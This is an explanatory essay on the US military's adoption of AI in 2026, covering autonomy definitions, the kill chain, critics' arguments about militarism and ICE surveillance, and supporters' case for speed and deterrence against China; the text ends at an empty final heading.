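# Military AI in the United States and the fear of a new arms race

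## What the US military means by AI and autonomy

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for tasks ranging from drafting memos to guiding missiles. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012 and has bought AI in earnest since 2017. AI became central to American defence policy in 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces in January to become "AI-first", and US forces used AI tools in a war against Iran from late February. Some critics see this as a new militarism or the start of an arms race with China, while the administration believes that a race is already under way and that the United States has to win it.

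People on every side of the argument use "AI" and "autonomy" loosely. Tan (2026) observed in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people routinely conflate the terms for different levels of autonomy. A claim that the Pentagon is "using AI in war" could refer to a clerk with a chatbot or a machine that hunts people, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

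### Software, drones and autonomous weapons

Measured by number of users, most military AI is office and analysis software. Hegseth's order (Department of War, 2026) sorts seven lead projects into warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise", meaning the running of the organisation itself. One of the enterprise projects, GenAI.mil, is meant to give three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models. Staff can use it for ordinary office work, such as formatting a document or summarising a contract. They can also use it to analyse video and imagery, which is no longer ordinary office work once the analysis goes into a file on a possible target.

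A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions while a human formally decides. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which displays information on a digital map. Bloomberg reported in *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) that the military was already using it in every combatant command, the headquarters that run US operations around the world. Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, described its AI tools in the Iran war as support of this kind, a way to manage enormous amounts of data quickly, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

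Remotely piloted drones are different because a person flies them from elsewhere over a continuous radio link. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts three to six people behind each strike by the small drones that Russia and Ukraine fly by video feed. They include a pilot, an operator who monitors the sensors and enemy jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. If the enemy cuts the link, most of these drones drift off course or fall. A war can therefore involve many drones but very little autonomy. The same paper estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine.

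An autonomous weapon needs no such link to choose its target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines it as any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". That wording dates from January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by President Trump in June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

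The 2012 version of the directive used "human operator" where the 2023 version uses "operator", a change that Human Rights Watch (2023) noted in its review. The 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so the new wording does not allow machines to supervise other machines.

### One strike, from detection to firing

Soldiers call the sequence that leads to an attack the "kill chain". Suppose a US headquarters is looking for a mobile missile launcher that the enemy moves along a valley road at night.

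Detection comes first. Satellites, drones and radio intercepts produce far more material than analysts can look through. Software can search all of it and mark on a map the shapes that resemble a launcher. It can do this alone, in the sense that nobody needs to look at every frame.

Next, the headquarters has to identify the object and track it. Software can compare the new image with older ones, suggest a probable identification and follow the vehicle when it moves. A mistake here is dangerous because everyone involved in later steps will rely on the wrong identification, but nobody has yet decided to attack.

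Next, somebody selects the target, which in US practice is a formal process with its own paperwork. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, on how to identify targets correctly and approve them. The manual includes a warning that careless work can damage the United States strategically. Software can help a good deal at this stage by ranking the candidates, drafting the file and suggesting which aircraft or missile is best placed to attack. A decision-support system only makes a recommendation, which an officer accepts or rejects.

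The weapon is fired after approval, and software has handled this stage alone for decades. Once a "fire and forget" missile leaves the aircraft, it uses its own sensor to steer to the target launcher while the pilot turns for home.

The Pentagon calls a weapon of this sort semi-autonomous. Under the directive, such a weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide itself on the final approach. The operator only has to decide which targets to attack.

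Under the directive, that decision means selecting an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Selecting a type of target, such as a model of tank, does not count. An officer who fires a missile at the launcher on the valley road is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the officer instead sends up a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles until it finds something to hit, with instructions to attack any launcher of that type in the valley, that is an autonomous weapon. The two weapons could carry the same sensor and much of the same code, but only in the first case did the officer choose the specific target before launch.

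US commanders draw a similar boundary between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain", according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. The distinction is clear on paper but is a weaker guide to what happens in a busy headquarters, because the definitions depend on whether a person selected the target, not on how well they did so. An officer who approves a recommendation in five seconds has formally made a decision, as has one who studies it for an hour.

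### In, on and out of the loop

A second vocabulary for the same ideas is common in public debate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches it to the Pentagon's categories:

| Phrase | Pentagon category | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon | Selects the target; the weapon attacks only that |
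| Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Watches, and can stop an attack |
| Human out of the loop | Autonomous weapon without such supervision | Activates the weapon |

A supervised weapon is still autonomous because it can attack without a human's approval. The supervisor can veto an attack, but only if there is enough time to intervene.

Officials often use the phrase "in the loop" as a reassurance, but its meaning is ambiguous. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 report, a Pentagon official maintained that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when US forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a March note, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that this means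 a human has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The official is right if "in the loop" means only that somebody chose to launch the weapon, but that meaning rules out almost nothing. The directive does not require a human to be in the loop in the stronger sense of picking each target.

### Autonomy without modern AI

The Pentagon classifies weapons as autonomous based on the human's role rather than the machine's sophistication, so autonomous weapons are not new. The US Navy has carried the Phalanx gun on its ships since 1980. Its radar detects an incoming missile, its computer checks the missile's speed and heading against preset limits, and, in automatic mode, the gun fires without human approval. This process uses no machine learning and needs none, because very few things over open sea approach a warship at the speed of a missile.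 Around the same time, the Navy had an early version of the Tomahawk missile that could have attacked Soviet ships without direct human control.

The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts systems that protect ships, bases or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire at objects and not at people.

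Modern AI could let autonomous weapons work in more places. Sari (2026), a legal working paper from the University of Exeter, notes that armed forces have so far used these weapons mainly against targets such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning can recognise targets in more changeable surroundings, so Sari expects autonomous targeting to spread to more kinds of target and place. Telling a launcher from a lorry on a road with other traffic is much harder than shooting at fast objects over water, and software that might attempt it has only recently become available.

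The definition also has some odd exclusions. The directive leaves out mines, although they attack with no operator present. It also leaves out cyber capabilities and all unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover a surveillance drone that flies entire missions by itself. The CSIS paper argues for a broader definition, under which software that can assign targets and direct drones without a human would itself count as an autonomous weapon, because the software would then be making the decision to kill. The title of Tan's article indicates that Tan thinks the existing definitions need only an update. This narrower view has some merit, since the directive already refers to a weapon "system", which arguably includes the software that controls a weapon. But a program that only makes recommendations, as Maven does, would fall outside the definition under either reading.

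Even specialists can be inconsistent about what counts as autonomy. The CSIS paper, which is about definitions, states in one place that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, with Russia's V2U the closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. To assess any claim that "killer robots" have or have not arrived, readers need to know who selected the target.

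### Arms race, security dilemma and militarism

An arms race happens when rival states build up forces unusually fast, each in response to the other. The standard example is Britain and Germany's competition to build battleships before the First World War. A state that buys many weapons for its own reasons is not in an arms race, and neither are two states that modernise at an ordinary rate. Officials use the phrase much more loosely. In Hegseth's January memorandum, for example, "AI arms race" appears in a passage about making software components easy to replace.

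A security dilemma exists when steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. For example, a missile battery that protects a base also protects any attack launched from it, so the rival has to plan for both defence and attack. This can start an arms race even if neither government wants a war. An arms race can also start without any misunderstanding, if one state is bent on conquest.

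Militarism is a disposition to rely on military force, spending and methods beyond what defence requires. Some writers use the term for budgets and wars, while others also include the influence of military priorities on companies and universities. A country could become more militaristic without a serious rival, and two governments could be stuck in an arms race that both would gladly leave. Evidence about American spending alone can therefore help establish whether the United States is militaristic, but establishing that there is an arms race also requires evidence about the rival country.

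### From Project Maven to the "AI-first" order

- April 2017: Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven to bring AI into military use, beginning with software that picked out objects in drone video.
- 2018: The Pentagon adopted its first AI strategy and opened a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.
- March 2021: The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had chartered, delivered its final report; on autonomous weapons, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the commission saw no need for a broad rewrite of the directive.
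- August 2023: Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other uncrewed systems within two years.
- January 2026: Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first".
- September 2026: Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, as Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reported; it was still taking shape in December, when Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the next deadlines.

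A foreign general staff would worry more about a plan for thousands of expendable drones than about a tool that sorts video, and it might not worry about a strategy document at all until money and weapons followed. Which of these developments would justify fear of an arms race?

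## The case that AI is feeding militarism without robots

Some critics think that the developments most worth fearing are not weapons at all. The plainest statement of this view is Common Dreams' *The Robots Are Not Here, But AI Is Still Supercharging US Militarism*, an opinion essay from about September 2025 on a progressive American news site. Melania Trump, the First Lady, had told a White House event that "the robots are here". The essay replies that they are not, and that Hollywood's killer machines are a poor guide to what the government already does with AI. The argument has four premises:

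1. Autonomous warfare, with drone swarms and battles at machine speed, is far beyond what present systems can do.
2. The promise of it still earns technology companies contracts and political influence.
3. What does work is surveillance and target-finding, meaning software that sorts through data and picks out people or objects.
4. Governments use this software to extend military methods, abroad in war and at home in policing and deportation.

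If all four premises are true, AI makes the United States more militaristic whether or not robot soldiers appear. The first premise matters less than the essay's title suggests, because if drone swarms did work, the armed forces would have one more tool and the argument about surveillance would not change.

### The promise and the people who sell it

The first premise is true only on a narrow reading, since simple autonomous weapons such as the Phalanx gun are decades old. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), a scholarly article on military automation, gives some reason to doubt the more ambitious plans. It argues that commercial AI succeeds in favourable institutional conditions that war may not provide. An online shop, for instance, has years of orderly records and customers who rarely try to deceive it, while an army faces an enemy who jams its radios and disguises its lorries.

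Some test results support the same conclusion. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, cites a 2024 press account of Maven's target recognition. The software correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent of the time in snow, while soldiers were right 84 percent of the time. In a 2021 Air Force test, another system detected missile threats only 25 percent of the time because the footage came from a different angle than its training data. These results are old for a fast-moving technology, so they are a poor guide to what the software can do in late 2026. They also count against the third premise as much as the first, since recognising a tank is a form of finding targets.

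Paul Lushenko, an Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, and Keith Carter of the US Naval War College argued that the promise survives poor results because of the people who make it. In *A new military-industrial complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), they complained that "tech bros" who stand to profit from military AI dominate the debate about it, although few have combat experience. They described a loop in which the Pentagon's dependence on commercial suppliers feeds talk of a global AI arms race, and that talk brings the suppliers more business.

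This complaint proves little by itself, because a person who profits from a claim may still be right. Lushenko and Carter also argued that analysts had drawn large conclusions from a few debatable examples in Gaza, Libya and Ukraine. The Common Dreams essay quotes them, but their views only partly support its case. They expected AI to make intelligence work and planning more efficient, and they accepted that "killer robots" might someday transform war. Their main worry was that hype would mislead the armed forces about how to modernise. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) called for rules to govern military AI, so Lushenko evidently doesn't think it is harmless.

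The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) reports that nine AI firms' spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million a year in a decade. The five largest traditional contractors still spend much more. According to Toh and Ayoub, Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million on lobbying in 2025, compared with Palantir's $4.4 million.

Jobs and responsibilities are better evidence of the industry's influence than lobbying totals. The Trump administration made four technology executives, including Palantir's chief technology officer, lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve to advise on AI. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with companies. Scale AI, which sells the Pentagon language models, has also been developing the Pentagon's framework for testing such models, so it has a say in how its own products are judged.

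### Military methods abroad and at home

The essay uses a definition of militarism from Jessica Katzenstein, an anthropologist who wrote a report for Brown University's Costs of War project. It covers military language, counterinsurgency tactics, the spread of paramilitary police units, and military ideas about when violence is legitimate and moral. Other accounts start with equipment. The Harvard Gazette (2023), in an article about Katzenstein's research, described police militarization as a federal practice of supplying military gear to police departments, a definition that many scholars extend to tactics and special units. Under Katzenstein's definition, a police force can become more militaristic without acquiring armoured vehicles, so software can count.

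The essay's main evidence about methods abroad is Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza. Toh and Ayoub describe press reports that some Israeli analysts checked the recommendations of a system called Lavender against one piece of human intelligence instead of the usual two, and that others accepted them without checking them. The Israeli military says its analysts verify such intelligence against other sources. These were Israeli decisions, even if American companies sold Israel cloud services. A more direct example of American practice is SKYNET, an intelligence programme that searched phone records in Pakistan for terrorism suspects. It marked a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda because he often travelled to areas where militants were active, and the US government put him on a watch list.

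At home, most of the evidence concerns Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people. ICE has based its case management system on Palantir's software since 2014, according to heise online's *The architecture of deportation and Palantir's role in the new ICE system*. In April 2025, ICE gave Palantir a contract of about $30 million to extend that system into one for deportation, called ImmigrationOS.

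ICE also uses a Palantir tool called ELITE. According to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, an investigation based on internal ICE material, the tool maps people whom ICE might deport, brings up a dossier on each of them and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Officers use the map to find places where many such people may live. Fortune's *ICE allegedly uses Palantir tool tracking Medicaid data* (2026) reported that some of the data come from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, answered Fortune's questions about the tool.

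ELITE closely resembles a military decision-support system such as Maven. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, quoted a line from ELITE's user guide about "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets", which is military language in Katzenstein's sense and familiar from American manhunts in Iraq and Afghanistan.

A second tool, Mobile Fortify, lets an agent photograph a face and look up the person's identity. It draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have used it on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). According to a report summarised in Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*, border agents in Chicago used the app on minors and did not seek consent, and the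 department has released no policy on the app, although members of Congress asked for one. The official defence, quoted in Newswav's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*, is that the app is "a lawful law-enforcement tool".

That defence misses the critics' point, because a lawful tool can still bring military habits into policing. A better reply is that police have always kept files, looked up addresses and compared photographs. Doing the same work faster isn't obviously military, and a phrase in a user guide is weak evidence of how officers think. The critics' case would be stronger with evidence that the software changed ICE's tactics, for example by leading it to raid whole neighbourhoods instead of looking for named individuals. 404 Media's account of how officers use the ELITE map suggests something like this but doesn't show how common it is.

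The essay's history is also questionable. It describes the AI now used in policing as modelled on Project Maven, but ICE's system was running on Palantir software three years before Maven began. Toh and Ayoub give a more complicated history. Palantir began as an idea for using PayPal's fraud-detection software against terrorists, and the company later sold its products to the armed forces, ICE and local police. Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, began building surveillance towers on the Mexican border in 2018 and later used the same software, Lattice, in drones for the military. The towers have cost about $861 million, not much less than the $912 million that Anduril earned from defence contracts in 2025. So military methods did reach domestic agencies, but a domestic agency also helped pay for tools that the military then bought.

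Most of this evidence does not involve soldiers. The Nation (2026) reported in March that ICE was using AI and facial recognition to identify protesters for possible prosecution, and that there was no indication that the Pentagon had joined in.

### Haste, prices and accountability

In *The Pentagon Is Going “AI First”* (2026), Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung predicted that Hegseth's haste would almost certainly lead to flawed weapons, exorbitant prices, less accountability and a faster AI arms race. Abou-Elias is at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, and Hartung studies the arms industry. In an earlier version, *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, they quoted Hegseth's claim in his memorandum that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They objected that the Pentagon would measure success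 by how fast it adopted AI and not by whether the AI was reliable.

The evidence for this case is largely historical. In the Vietnam era, General William Westmoreland thought that electronic sensors might transform the battlefield as much as the helicopter or the tank had, but the Viet Cong found simple countermeasures. After the 1991 Gulf War, contractors and the Pentagon claimed that laser-guided weapons could destroy one target with one bomb. Congress's auditors calculated that the coalition had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target it destroyed. The coalition still won the war, so this example shows that contractors and the Pentagon exaggerated, but not that the weapons failed.

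Toh and Ayoub have firmer evidence on prices. A 1962 law makes contractors certify their costs on some large contracts, so that a company without competitors can't easily overcharge. Congress has raised the rule's threshold from $100,000 to $10 million and has exempted firms that don't usually work for the military, which benefits newcomers from Silicon Valley. TransDigm, a spare-parts supplier, exploited the threshold then in force to avoid certification on 95 percent of its contracts between 2017 and 2019, and made $20.8 million in excess profits.

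The best example of flawed equipment is a headset meant to show soldiers computer-generated information about the battlefield. The Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for it in 2021. The Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable using it. By 2023 the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, and most of the soldiers who tried the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. The case supports the general claim that poor testing is expensive, though it happened before the "AI-first" order and can't be blamed on it. Hegseth has since halved the staff of the office that oversees the testing of major weapons.

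The prediction of a faster arms race is the weakest of the four. It depends on how China responds, and Abou-Elias and Hartung offer no evidence about that.

### How a technology can disappoint and still do harm

The critics argue both that AI works too badly to fight wars and that it is too dangerous to tolerate. These claims are compatible if the harm comes from the technology's failures, its misuse or the money spent on it, though the critics differ on which of these they mean.

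Abou-Elias and Hartung focus on failure and spending. So does The New Republic's *A.I. Won’t Transform War. It’ll Only Make Venture Capitalists Richer*, which warns that complex military software could malfunction, be compromised by a cyberattack or cause unintended escalation. Better testing and tighter price controls would address much of this criticism.

The Common Dreams essay is mostly about misuse. It describes US militarism and the repression of dissent as illegitimate even without AI, and it predicts that the government will deliberately use flawed definitions of a "security threat" to generate targets. On this view, better software makes matters worse. Gadget Review's *ICE Agents Carry 20 Million Deportation Targets on Their iPhones* reports that Matthew Elliston, an ICE official, said Palantir's technology raised the agency's success rate in locating people from 27 to 80 percent.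 If ICE should not be pursuing these people at all, that increase is harmful. The essay also complains that the technology fails, because facial recognition is biased and produces false suspects. This complaint is in tension with the first, since fixing the bias would also make the system more useful for repression.

Militarised policing is a precedent outside AI for a practice that fails to achieve its aims and also does harm. Mummolo (2018), in *Militarization Fails to Enhance Police Safety or Reduce Crime*, found that militarising the police neither protected officers nor reduced crime, and that it may have damaged their reputation.

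Other critics reject the essay's priorities. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, in its report *A.I. Joe*, finds nothing "inherently worrisome" in the military's adoption of AI but regards autonomous weapons as a grave danger and a central part of the problem. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) has opposed technologies of violence in general since 1915, so a weapon's accuracy or price would not change its position.

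The domestic evidence has little bearing on an arms race. An app that helps ICE find a family in Minneapolis does not threaten China, so it gives China no reason to build missiles.

In the AI Now Institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, argues that the idea of a race with China helps companies win government favours and avoid safety checks on military AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that the risk thresholds for defence systems date from the arms race with the Soviet Union, and that people now cite a race with China as a reason to drop them. Such talk could start a real race if China believed it and armed in response, though China may also be arming for its own reasons. Neither Abou-Elias and Hartung nor the Common Dreams essay considers what China would do if the Pentagon slowed down, which is the first thing supporters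 of military AI want to know.

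## The case for building military AI faster

Supporters of military AI think that China would keep building it even if the United States paused, and that a pause would only give rivals time to catch up. In an order the White House published on 5 June 2026, President Trump complained that earlier administrations had slowed the armed forces with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors kept deploying their own AI.

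Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already made the case more bluntly in his "AI-first" memorandum of 9 January. The Pentagon issued two other memorandums that day, and Hegseth followed them with a speech on 12 January, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

### The January memorandum

Hegseth wrote in the Department of War memorandum that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He believed that the United States was already ahead. Among its advantages he listed computing power, model innovation, capital markets and two decades of data from real operations, which no other military could replicate. To build on that lead he set up seven "pace-setting projects":

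- Swarm Forge: elite combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI-enabled weapons, and against them.
- Agent Network: developers build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps, to help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.
- Ender's Foundry: the armed forces use AI to improve their simulations, so that they stay ahead of enemies who also have AI.
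- Open Arsenal: engineers turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant: planners replace "static postures and speculation" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure", which seems to mean acting on a rival and measuring the response.
- GenAI.mil: staff get commercial AI models at every level of classification.
- Enterprise Agents: offices get AI agents for administrative work.

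Each project has a single leader, who reports every month and had six months to arrange a first demonstration. The rest of the memorandum is mostly about removing delays. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest AI models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. An office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's chief AI office has seven days to justify the refusal. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomy face a budget review.

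A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning the Pentagon's own rules rather than laws passed by Congress. Hegseth's list of possible obstacles includes testing, certification, contracting and hiring. Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, is also a Pentagon rule, and the memorandum does not exempt it from waiver.

AI companies usually have usage policies that forbid certain applications of their models. Hegseth wanted no such limits on lawful military work, so he gave officials 180 days to add the words "any lawful use" to contracts for AI services. This demand soon led to a public break with the AI company Anthropic.

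The line about "imperfect alignment" that Abou-Elias and Hartung objected to is in the same paragraph as "speed wins". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to do what people intend, though Hegseth didn't define the word. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". An army at war will often accept a weapon that sometimes fails because having none would be worse.

Supporters also complain that the Pentagon buys things badly, a criticism one can accept without believing there is an arms race. In his written testimony to the Senate, *On the Department of War Budget Request for Fiscal Year 2027*, Hegseth (2026) called traditional programmes "notoriously slow and rigid" and a poor fit for software that changes constantly.

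### The June order

Trump's order covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Agencies must adopt AI faster, tailor commercial products to their needs, check that the systems work, and hold commanders accountable for how they use the systems. Trump gave agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers.

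Agencies must also make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A general can't plan a campaign around software that a supplier might withdraw halfway through. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

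The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists three benefits of military AI: protecting American troops, making operations more precise so that they harm fewer civilians, and preserving "technological overmatch" against every adversary. The second claim turns the usual humanitarian objection into an argument for speed, because if better software spares civilians, delaying it would mean more civilian deaths. Whether it spares them depends on how commanders use it, and the fact sheet contains no evidence on this.

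Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the order as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon, saw more continuity than change from the Biden memorandum that the order replaced. He approved of the order's emphasis on human responsibility but doubted that people would trust this White House to carry it out. EPIC, a privacy group, dismissed the order's assurances about civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

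Trump's order is stricter on reliability than Hegseth's memorandum. It requires agencies to assure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" by design. "Steerability" means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Five months earlier, Hegseth had been willing to accept imperfect alignment.

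### A rival that expects to lose

One argument for moving quickly is deterrence. In his testimony, Hegseth described the aim in the Pacific as "being so strong that aggression is not even considered". He called this deterrence by denial, which means a rival stays at peace because it expects an attack to fail, not because it fears punishment.

Suppose Chinese commanders are considering an invasion of Taiwan. They would have to carry an army across about 100 miles of sea. If they expect thousands of drones to sink most of the ships, they will advise against it. The drones have to be cheap, because China can build ships and missiles in great numbers. The United States should hurry to build them before a crisis, because nobody can build enough during one.

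Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer and one of the executives whom the Army made lieutenant colonels, thinks deterrence has already broken down. Sankar (2025) wrote in a treatise for the Senate hearing *To receive testimony on defense innovation and acquisitions reform* that the West had "empirically lost deterrence". His evidence included Russia's seizure of Crimea and later war in Ukraine, China's militarisation of the Spratly Islands, more than 300 Iranian attacks on American bases and the massacre in Israel in October 2023. He was still making the claim in March 2026, according to Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has 'lost deterrence'* (2026). But in Fox News' *America is 'humiliating' adversaries with advanced military tech*, an interview about the Iran war, he said the country had "just started to restore" it.

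Sankar's company, Palantir, stands to gain from what he recommends. The Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025) found that Palantir had hired veterans of the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and Congress. In April 2026 Palantir published a manifesto arguing that the technology industry has done too little for defence. Fortune (2026) reported that Palantir believes technology companies owe the United States a "moral debt" for their success.

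Sankar's list is weaker evidence than it looks. The United States had by far the strongest armed forces in the world when Russia took Crimea in 2014, but it had never promised to fight for Crimea, so more American weapons might not have changed Russia's decision. Defenders of the argument can answer that denial depends on the resistance an attacker expects where it attacks, not on total strength. Russia seems to have expected a quick victory in Ukraine in 2022 and might not have invaded if it had foreseen years of fighting. This answer is plausible, but it supports arming Ukraine or Taiwan more directly than it supports building military AI.

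A rival may also attack because it expects to be weaker later. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 partly because an oil embargo and American rearmament were shifting the balance of power against it, even though some of its leaders doubted that it could win a long war. A fast American build-up could give China a similar reason to act early. Hegseth answered this concern with reassurance, telling the Senate that he wanted "a balanced relationship" with China, not domination, and more communication between the two militaries.

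His other statements make this reassurance harder to believe. The January memorandum opens with the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". At the April hearing, a senator asked whether American troops should go into battle with an overwhelming and fear-inducing technological advantage. Hegseth replied, "Overwhelming is the goal in every scenario" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Request*, 2026). Cautious planners in Beijing would probably give his reassurance little weight and prepare for American dominance.

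### Cheap drones and lost time

The Wall Street Journal's *The Business of American Military Deterrence*, an article on Sankar's views, mentions a $2 million interceptor that shoots down a $2,000 drone, so an attacker can buy a thousand drones for the price of one interceptor. The article also says American antiship missiles would run out on the eighth day of a war over Taiwan.

Supporters of military AI want the United States to be the side that spends less in such exchanges. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, described how AI can help in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, an ABC News report (Lee, 2026). A Tomahawk cruise missile relies on expensive guidance equipment and costs millions of dollars, while a drone with AI can navigate using camera images of the ground. Allen said the drone was "probably less reliable" but cost a fraction as much, so a commander could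 afford to lose many.

If the contest is over who can build more drones, the United States could lose, because China may be better at making cheap things. Sankar himself wrote that America was the best at mass production in the Second World War, but that its adversary is now. He also blamed American regulation for the rise of DJI, the Chinese drone maker.

Supporters of the drone plan have two replies. The first is that Taiwan's defenders have the easier job, since they need to sink transport ships, which are expensive and slow to replace, while China can't land an army with cheap drones. The second, which Sankar made in an interview with Fox News, is that AI may narrow the manufacturing gap. The point about ships is stronger, but it works only if the drones are already within range when the fighting starts, because small drones can't fly across the Pacific.

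At the April hearing, Senator Mark Kelly asked how many years the Pentagon would need to replace the munitions it had used against Iran. Hegseth answered "months and years, fast," adding that it depended on the weapon. Sankar estimated that a major new weapon takes a decade or two to arrive in quantity and concluded that a rival fears a country's ability to keep producing weapons more than its stockpile. He blamed the Pentagon's buying habits for the delay. Budgeting for a new project takes about two years, and specialist defence contractors, which have few commercial customers to keep them competitive, now receive 86 percent of spending on major weapons, up from 6 percent before the Berlin Wall fell.

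All of this is good evidence about missiles and factories, but the Pentagon can copy software to a thousand headquarters in a day. Hegseth's own 30-day rule depends on the Pentagon being able to install a new model within a month. A military that waited could skip the poor early models and adopt a better one.

Supporters could reply that the model itself takes less time than the preparation. Before an officer can use the model, someone has to organise the data, approve the security arrangements, train the staff and rewrite the tactics, and much of Hegseth's memorandum concerns this work. This is a good reason to start practising early, but a much weaker reason to put a model into a weapon before anyone has tested it properly.

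A lead in software may also be hard to keep. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) warns that rivals don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can copy the abilities of the public frontier models on which those systems rely. They can do this through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Trump's order directs agencies to help companies defend against it. An advantage that lasts only months would not be the "decisive and enduring" one Trump promised, though a supporter might see its short life as a reason to use it quickly.

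### Speed and reliability

Hegseth treated speed and alignment as a trade-off, but he did not estimate the risk of moving too slowly or the risk of imperfect alignment. The deterrence argument itself suggests this was a mistake, because a rival has less to fear from American AI that it expects to fail in battle, and an American commander who distrusts a system may leave it switched off.

The best argument for speed is that enemies won't wait for the United States to perfect its software. Allen told ABC News that the United States had the edge in military AI performance, but that Russia was willing to introduce AI faster because it cared much less about civilian casualties and friendly fire. He also thought the Pentagon's existing system protected effectively against misuse. Hegseth's memorandum adds that "failure accelerates learning", which is a sensible rule for a desert exercise where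 a failed drone costs a few thousand dollars, but a bad one for choosing targets near a school.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told Hegseth at the hearing that she hadn't yet heard him rule out letting AI make final targeting decisions. Hegseth later called the suggestion "a classic Anthropic talking point" and insisted that a human was in the loop, but he didn't say how much time or information that human would have.

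### A race without a named rival

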